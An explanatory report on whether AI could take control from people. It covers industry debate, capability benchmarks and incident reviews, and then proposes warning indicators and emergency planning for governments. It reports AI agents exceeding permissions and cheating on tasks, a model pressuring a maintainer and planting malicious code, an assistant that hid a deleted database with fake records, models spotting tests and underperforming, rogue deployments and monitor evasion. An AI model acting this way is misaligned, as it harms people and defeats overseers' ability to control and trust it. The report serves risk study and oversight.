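In November 2026, leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about handing decisions to AI. On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

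Mills also quoted several earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

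Executives at rival companies had already spoken up for human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, his central distinction was between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is clearly desirable in many cases. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.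 Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios stood by its report.

The companies all had reasons to sound reassuring, because they compete for customers, investors and political goodwill, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before. None of these leaders publicly defended a government run by AI. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, put the popular objection in religious terms, saying that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

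Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described a less visible danger a few weeks earlier in a lecture at Harvard. He said there is a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies, which people accept because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own view rather than OpenAI's. If he is right about the industry, the belief could help bring about the result, since people who consider a handover inevitable have little reason to pay for the means to reverse it.

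Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but enough tasks can add up to governing. Assessing one tax return is a task, but assessing all of them, under a law that nobody else can apply, is a large part of governing. A country could get from one to the other without ever voting to let AI govern. Amodei does accept some limits on tasks. He thinks it may make sense to slow or stop automation that would destroy too many jobs, and he wants people to supervise AI that helps to build its successors.

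On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on such limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Amodei's approach restricts what institutions hand over to AI, whereas this one restricts how far AI outperforms people. It would work only if nearly every leading developer complied, including those in China, because a company that stopped alone would soon fall behind its competitors. It also wouldn't have helped the tax authority, because the software there only had to outperform people at tax work.

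## What does the evidence from present AI systems show?

By late 2026, AI systems could beat most experts at many well-defined technical tasks, and they sometimes broke limits set by their operators to finish a job. There is much less evidence that they seek lasting power, or that they could keep it if people tried to stop them.

The Joint Research Centre's claim, that AI could shift power dynamics if it surpassed human capabilities, is too broad to test in one go. For AI to take power from people against their will, four things have to be true:

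1. AI surpasses people at the kinds of work that bring power.
2. AI systems tend to act against their operators' wishes.
3. They can do so without people catching or stopping them.
4. People give them enough access to important systems for it to matter.

These questions are close to the three conditions for active loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Capability is split into two questions here because a system can be very good at programming and still be easy to switch off.

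### Does AI surpass people?

The Joint Research Centre's 2024 study described AI as poor at analytical thinking. That was a reasonable criticism of chatbots at the time, but it is now badly out of date.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the coding and optimisation tasks.

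AI agents can sometimes manage much longer projects. In a test called MirrorCode, they have to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says they can complete tasks of this kind that would take a person weeks.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen similar progress in science. It wrote private sets of questions on general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. Experts with a PhD or similar experience averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By December 2025, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models had far surpassed them in biology and were quickly catching up in chemistry. In computer security, models completed 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later.

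A time horizon of 27 hours means the model fails half of the tasks of that length. This matters little when a programmer can run the model again. But a system that tried to take control in secret and failed half the time would soon alert the people it was trying to deceive.

The 27-hour estimate is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that the human times were exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour estimate could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

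Fithian (2026) found a different problem with the scale in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore increase from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

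Time horizons have also been hard to forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Soon afterwards, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative. METR's November figure was close to the original guess, though it was measured on a harder set of tasks.

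Models do worse on tasks whose answers software can't check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving on these tasks too. METR rated newer ones "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

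Work inside companies is often messier than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam tested projections rather than METR's direct measurements, so part of the gap may come from the projection method. Still, a government would be wrong to read a 27-hour horizon as "AI can replace an engineer for three days."

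METR also found in early 2026 that AI agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents' actions. A system would need these skills to take power from people who were resisting it. AI has surpassed most people at much analytical work, but there is no comparable evidence that it has surpassed them at politics or deception.

This could change quickly if AI speeds up its own development, which is how GO-Science's Take-Off scenario begins. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found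 most informative, saying it could help competitors.

### Do systems act against their operators' wishes?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) draws on METR's own tests, published and private reports of incidents, and information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored these models.

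AI agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions, to complete the task or to look as if they had. They cheated in about 16% of their apparent successes on hard tasks, according to URIBurner (2026), an online summary of the report. However, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action outside an artificial scenario to gain long-term power.

A more serious incident happened during AISI's own testing in July 2026. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic normally adds against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In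 the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and pressured its maintainer. AISI (2026) found that the incident caused no real-world harm but still considered it serious.

Nine out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs, the model's underlying rate in this test could be from about 11% to 35%. The rate in ordinary use is probably far lower, since most users don't ask a model to break into a network and don't switch off its safeguards.

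The model could have made an honest mistake about which people were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people, which a simple misunderstanding can't explain. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

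Anthropic also searched its own records for other incidents and found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. These cases are weaker evidence of disobedience, because the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access but had mistakenly connected them to the internet.

Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The review found the four incidents already known and nothing similar or worse, which is some reassurance that such incidents are rare. But an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four, and a search for internet access could miss a model that misbehaves offline.

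So far, AI systems have mostly broken rules to get a job done. That could still lead to a loss of control, even if a system had no aim of taking over a country. If a grid company told its software to keep the power on at all costs, the software might block the engineers' stop command because shutting down would interrupt the supply.

### What good behaviour in a test proves

Much of the evidence that models behave well comes from tests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before. In 96% of cases in one set of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

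Suppose the grid company's engineers think there is a 10% chance that their software would disobey them in an emergency. They stage a fake emergency that would expose a disobedient system nine times out of ten. If the software behaves well, the chance that it is disobedient falls from 10% to about 1%.

If a disobedient system would recognise the fake emergency 96% of the time, and would always behave well when it did, the test would expose it less than 4% of the time. A pass should then lower the engineers' estimate only from 10% to about 9.7%.

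Repeating the test may add very little, because a system that spots one fake emergency will probably spot the next one for the same reason. If recognising a test were instead a matter of luck, 100 tests would expose a disobedient system about 97% of the time.

The 96% doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything. A model can consider that it might be in a test without being sure, and it may behave the same way whatever it concludes. But Mythos 5.2's good results can't show whether its behavior depends on that conclusion.

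AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and both saw better behaviour from newer models. But they disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the newer models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations fit the test results, but they imply very different behaviour outside a test.

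Models could also hide what they can do. AISI found that some models could deliberately underperform when researchers told them to. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reported no evidence yet of models attempting this spontaneously. If a model did underperform spontaneously, evaluators could underestimate its abilities as well as its willingness to misuse them.

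Bad behaviour in a test remains strong evidence, even when a model attacks people it believes are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as an important sign of failed alignment, because a model can easily convince itself, for bad reasons, that nobody is real.

### Could a system get away with it?

In early 2026, AI agents probably could not have operated outside human control for long. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* judged that agents inside four AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also judged that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

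AISI's RepliBench tests measure how well models perform the steps they would need to copy themselves across the internet. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy of themselves elsewhere and keep access to it. The tests took place in simplified environments, and AISI points out that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could copy itself in practice or would try to.

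People could also still read much of what the models were planning. METR found that the most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so another AI system could monitor that reasoning. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model could defeat some of the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had had access to the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors as the researcher did.

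*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving model were weakening in AISI's tests of new models. Some were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that its safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

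In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put less weight on safeguards or alignment training. But they did not accept Anthropic's case for the conclusion. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is a second opinion on the company's argument and includes no new tests of the models.

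METR has reached similarly mixed verdicts on another danger, AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from models up to Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In November, METR again agreed that the risk was low for Anthropic's mid-July models, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

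Limited capability provides only temporary safety, so a judgement that rests on what models can't do needs frequent updating. If time horizons on software tasks kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would have grown about two and a half times between mid-July and early December 2026. This doesn't mean that the danger grew by as much, because skill at long software tasks isn't the same as skill at evading people.

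Outsiders also can't easily tell how far to rely on these assessments. Anthropic could veto Jurkovic and colleagues' review, although it made no redactions. The companies couldn't veto publication of the *Frontier Risk Report*, but any of them could have quietly dropped out before approving the use of its private information. METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

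### Do people give AI enough access?

AI companies already give their systems a great deal of access. METR found that agents did significant engineering work at the four companies in its study, which puts these agents close to the development of future models. AISI reports that people are increasingly building AI agents into critical infrastructure and trusting them with tasks such as transferring valuable assets, but it gives no figure for how many power grids, banks or ministries depend on AI agents.

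Access is the easiest of the four conditions to change. The July incident could affect real people only because AISI had connected the model to the internet, which was its standard practice in such tests. AISI has since stopped doing this. A power company could also deny its software access to the stop switch, though it would lose some of the convenience it bought the software for.

The evidence on passive loss of control is much thinner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. In an AISI survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year and 4% did so every day. These findings suggest AI can influence people, but they don't show that people have handed over important decisions or couldn't take them back. METR's *Frontier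 Risk Report* left out indirect ways AI could undermine human control, as URIBurner notes.

### Why experts still disagree

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February before the summer's incidents, found that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The experts remained divided on how likely a future loss of control was. The previous edition had reported that some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

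Experts disagree partly about whether progress in programming will carry over to other skills. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. Developers have no similarly easy way to check the skills needed to seize power. An expert who thinks that strategic judgement needs a different kind of training has reason to expect slower progress towards a takeover. Another might reply that models can already do weeks of programming work, and that a system that good at finding weaknesses in software may not need much political skill.

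Experts also interpret the incidents differently. The minister Kanishka Narayan treated the summer's incidents mainly as failures of ordinary security. Järviniemi and colleagues also saw failures of alignment, because the model attacked even though it could state that real people would suffer. An incident can involve both. If poor security was the main cause, stronger barriers may be enough. But a model that disregards harm to finish a task could become more dangerous as it gets better at getting around those barriers.

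Since 2024, evidence has grown most for the claim that AI could surpass people, at least in work with checkable answers. The evidence that AI systems act against their operators' wishes is also much stronger, because it now includes incidents involving real people as well as artificial tests. People have given AI more access to important work, and AISI's latest results suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor.

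There is still no good evidence that AI systems pursue lasting power of their own accord, or that they could keep it against determined opposition. No one has shown that people would lose power simply because AI had surpassed them, since that depends on what people let AI do.

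## How could governments tell whether the risk is growing?

Governments could decide in advance which early signs of lost control to look for, who will measure them, and what results should trigger action. Researchers have proposed ways to do this, borrowing from military intelligence, safety engineering and emergency planning. But by early December 2026, no government appeared to have published a set of warning signs with agreed triggers, or to have rehearsed its response to an AI system that nobody could stop.

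### A method from the Cold War

After the Second World War, American intelligence analysts developed a method called "indications and warning" to spot an attack before it began. They listed what an enemy would probably do first, such as moving troops or stockpiling equipment, and watched for those actions. An item on the list is an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is an indication. For example, "fuel convoys move to the border" is an indicator, while a satellite photograph of a convoy is an indication.

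Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply the method to AI. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and drew on four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers, expert interviews and two simulated crises. They propose seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without permission
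- pursuing a wrong goal learned in training
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour

A system that acquires resources without permission may leave traces, such as unexpected network connections, but a wrong goal can stay hidden until circumstances change. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

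Observers then turn the indications into a warning level:

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications, even in research |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
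| 5 | Control measures have failed and harm is occurring on a large scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"*, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Britain's terrorism threat levels as a precedent for levels meant to help policymakers judge when to pause and intervene.

That requires people to agree on the level, and the institute's own use of the scale shows how hard this is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates the incidents of summer 2026 as Level 2. In one, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the production database of Hugging Face, another AI company, taking about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Another was the AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code. The institute identified three indicators at once in that test, a criterion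 the table lists under Level 4. It chose Level 2 because the behaviour had reached real systems and all the incidents involved acquiring resources without permission. The table doesn't make clear whether a case must meet all of a level's criteria or only one.

Someone who applied the table strictly could also raise a severe alarm over a small accident. In 2025, a coding assistant wiped a company's database, then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count three indicators in that case, and it also involved concealment and harm, so it fits most of the description of Level 4 even though the damage was limited to one company.

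The bigger gap is that all seven indicators are about how AI behaves. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, and they recognise that people could give up control to AI without resisting. But they have no indicator for people losing skills, leaving decisions unread or depending on software. A country could stay at Level 0 even if its officials no longer checked their software, as long as the software always followed instructions.

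### Tracing a path from hazard to harm

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, provides a way to look for those missing signs. Chin describes sudden and gradual loss of control along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone intend it? | Varies | No |
| Does the AI succeed at something unwanted, or fail at something wanted? | It succeeds | Varies |
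| Who causes it: people or AI? | AI | Varies |
| How many agents are involved? | One | Many |
| Is the causal path linear? | Yes | No; effects interact and feed back |
| Who suffers? | Those involved | Those involved |
| Is the harm direct or a side effect of earlier harm? | Direct | Varies |

These labels are subjective, as Chin acknowledges. A summary elsewhere in the paper has different labels for gradual loss of control on the second and last dimensions. It's also odd to say that sudden loss of control harms only those involved, because Chin's example ends in human extinction, which would kill people who had never used AI.

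Chin then traces each risk from a hazard, through an event, to its consequences. In the sudden case, which comes from a work of fiction, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is its making biological weapons and building drones, and the consequence is extinction. In the gradual case, AI becomes good at many tasks, companies use it widely, and it displaces workers until people can't afford what they need to survive and they lose their autonomy.

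Sudden and gradual loss of control call for different kinds of monitoring. Chin would stop the sudden kind near the start, for instance by halting development when AI comes close to automating dangerous amounts of AI research, because later signs might not leave enough time to act. In the gradual case, the hazard is useful technology that people want, so most prevention has to happen later, as organisations adopt it. Officials could have years of data to study.

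Chin's historical analogies illustrate the problem of timing. In Chile, Salvador Allende's coalition increased its share of the vote to 44% six months before the military overthrew him in 1973, so anyone watching only elections would have missed the danger. Traders had spent years automating the market before the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares and prices then rebounded, all within half an hour. But people carried out the coup and the market recovered, so neither case shows how often a warning sign would precede a lasting loss of control to AI.

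### An illustrative warning system for a power grid

The two methods can be combined by giving each step of the pathway an indicator. The following invented example narrows Chin's gradual path to one country's grid companies. Its thresholds are placeholders, and engineers would have to set the real ones.

| Step | Indicator | Who holds the data | Reading that triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do control-room work | Share of simulated shifts in which it matches experienced engineers | Software developer and grid companies | Above 90%: the regulator starts collecting the readings below |
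| Companies adopt it | Share of grid decisions that AI proposes | Grid companies | Above 50%: yearly rehearsals without AI become compulsory |
| Engineers stop checking | Number of deliberately faulty plans they catch, out of 20 | Regulator, which plants the faults in a simulator | Fewer than 16: engineers must review fewer plans per shift |
| Skills disappear | Number of engineers who have run the grid by hand in the past year | Grid companies | Too few to cover every shift for a month: companies must train more |
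| People can't take over | Time needed to restore manual control in a full rehearsal | Grid companies and regulator | Longer than hospitals' backup power lasts: AI may no longer act without approval |

The third indicator uses planted faults rather than the rate at which engineers approve the software's plans, because a 99% approval rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading the plans. Engineers who let a dangerous plan through in the simulator are clearly not checking well enough.

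Even a good indicator produces false alarms. Suppose the engineers really catch 90% of faults. By chance, they would still catch fewer than 16 out of 20 in about 4% of tests. If the regulator tested ten companies every three months, it would raise one or two false alarms a year. Waiting for two bad results in a row from the same company would cut this to about one false alarm every 13 years. But if the engineers' true rate fell to 60%, waiting for the second result would delay the alarm by at least three months.

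If the software in the example were secretly planning to resist a shutdown, all five readings could still look fine until the rehearsal, or even after it. So the regulator would also need some of the institute's indicators of AI behaviour.

### Signs that only companies can see

Signs of active loss of control are mostly in AI companies' own records. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience with funding from AISI, tries to monitor them from outside. It logged more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026).

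The Observatory's count is the closest thing to an official indicator, but it relies on what users post on X. The total could double because AI is behaving worse, because more people are using AI agents, or because people became more alert after the Hugging Face story broke that month. A count per million hours of use would help separate these explanations, but only the companies know how many hours their agents run. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), repeats the Observatory's figure, so it isn't independent confirmation.

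The companies' own numbers may be far larger. *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many could be trivial, but outsiders can't check. Victims may also fail to notice an intrusion. The institute points out that Hugging Face used AI in its own defences, which probably made the agent easier to detect.

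The Observatory says companies should monitor and disclose serious incidents, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Disclosure would help most if every company reported the same details, but after the summer's incidents each organisation published different ones. Companies also can't report incidents they don't detect. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

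### Warning signs without a history

Nobody knows how often deception or resistance to shutdown would come before an AI takeover, because there is no record of one. Cold War analysts, by contrast, could compare troop movements with those before earlier wars.

A sign is informative only if it is more common when the danger is real. Suppose officials put the chance of a serious loss of control next year at 1%, and a particular sign would appear in 80% of the years that lead to one. Seeing the sign should raise their estimate to about 4% if it also appears in 20% of harmless years, or to about 14% if it appears in only 5% of them. Officials could measure how often the sign appears in harmless years if they knew which years were harmless, but the 80% would be a guess.

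Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reply that the method is useful whatever the probability, because it gives people a shared picture of what is happening and time to prepare. They also admit that AI could escape control in ways nobody has foreseen, that a system might already be in wide use by Level 4, and that it could act faster than people can respond. Chin similarly presents one scenario for each risk, without probabilities, to find places to intervene. An incomplete set of scenarios can still serve that purpose, but governments would be wrong to treat a lack of warning signs in the indicators as proof of safety.

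### Preparing for an emergency

Emergency planners depend less on predicting exactly how control would be lost. A team that can quickly disconnect a data centre may not need to know in advance why it will have to. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the American government to prepare in this way, and loss of control was one of the three scenarios they considered.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), a RAND study commissioned by the British government, found gaps at every stage of a response. Experts didn't agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs were best, and detection relied heavily on developers' own tests and monitoring. Nobody had set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection were essential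 for containment but might not be enough, especially if the AI had gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed.

Their recommendations follow the same stages. Governments and developers should agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should write escalation procedures, practise them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments should consider compulsory incident reporting and protect whistleblowers. These measures would partly address the problem of signs that only companies can see.

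Responding quickly increases the risk of acting on a false alarm. If officials disconnected the grid's software because they misread a log, they could cause the blackout they were trying to prevent. A graded response would reduce this danger. One doubtful reading might lead only to closer monitoring, while several independent readings would justify disconnection.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. An emergency team can still help in the costly cases, but for the impossible ones governments have to invest beforehand in limiting what an AI system could attack. Neither kind of preparation does much about a gradual loss of control, where somebody has to act on the earlier measurements.

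### Have governments tried any of this?

Some of the institutions needed to track the risk already exist. Britain's technology department has a Central AI Risk Function, which works with AISI to reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks, including loss of control, according to the House of Lords Library. In the United States, a bill introduced in September 2025 would have the Department of Energy evaluate loss-of-control scenarios. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research topic, so officials don't have a finished method to adopt. Some governments may use classified indicators.

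The official exercises closest to simulating a loss of control were about people misusing AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three that RAND Europe developed with AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyber attacks. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on an American exercise about simulated Chinese attacks. A think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, did simulate a loss of control at an AI company, in April and June 2025. Canada's March 2025 workshop considered a rogue superintelligence in order to develop scenarios.

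In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) distrusts such exercises, arguing that cyber policy has repeated the same pattern for thirty years, in which experts imagine a catastrophe and the media treat the scenario itself as evidence of a threat. That is a fair warning about how people use the results. An exercise can still show whether officials know what to do, even though it can't show that an attack is likely.

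In the European exercises, officials often could not tell whether the risk was growing. Without agreed thresholds, they debated whether they faced a national crisis when they should have been responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and contracts as leverage to get more information. That could work on a company that is withholding what it knows, but in a real loss of control the company might know as little as the government.
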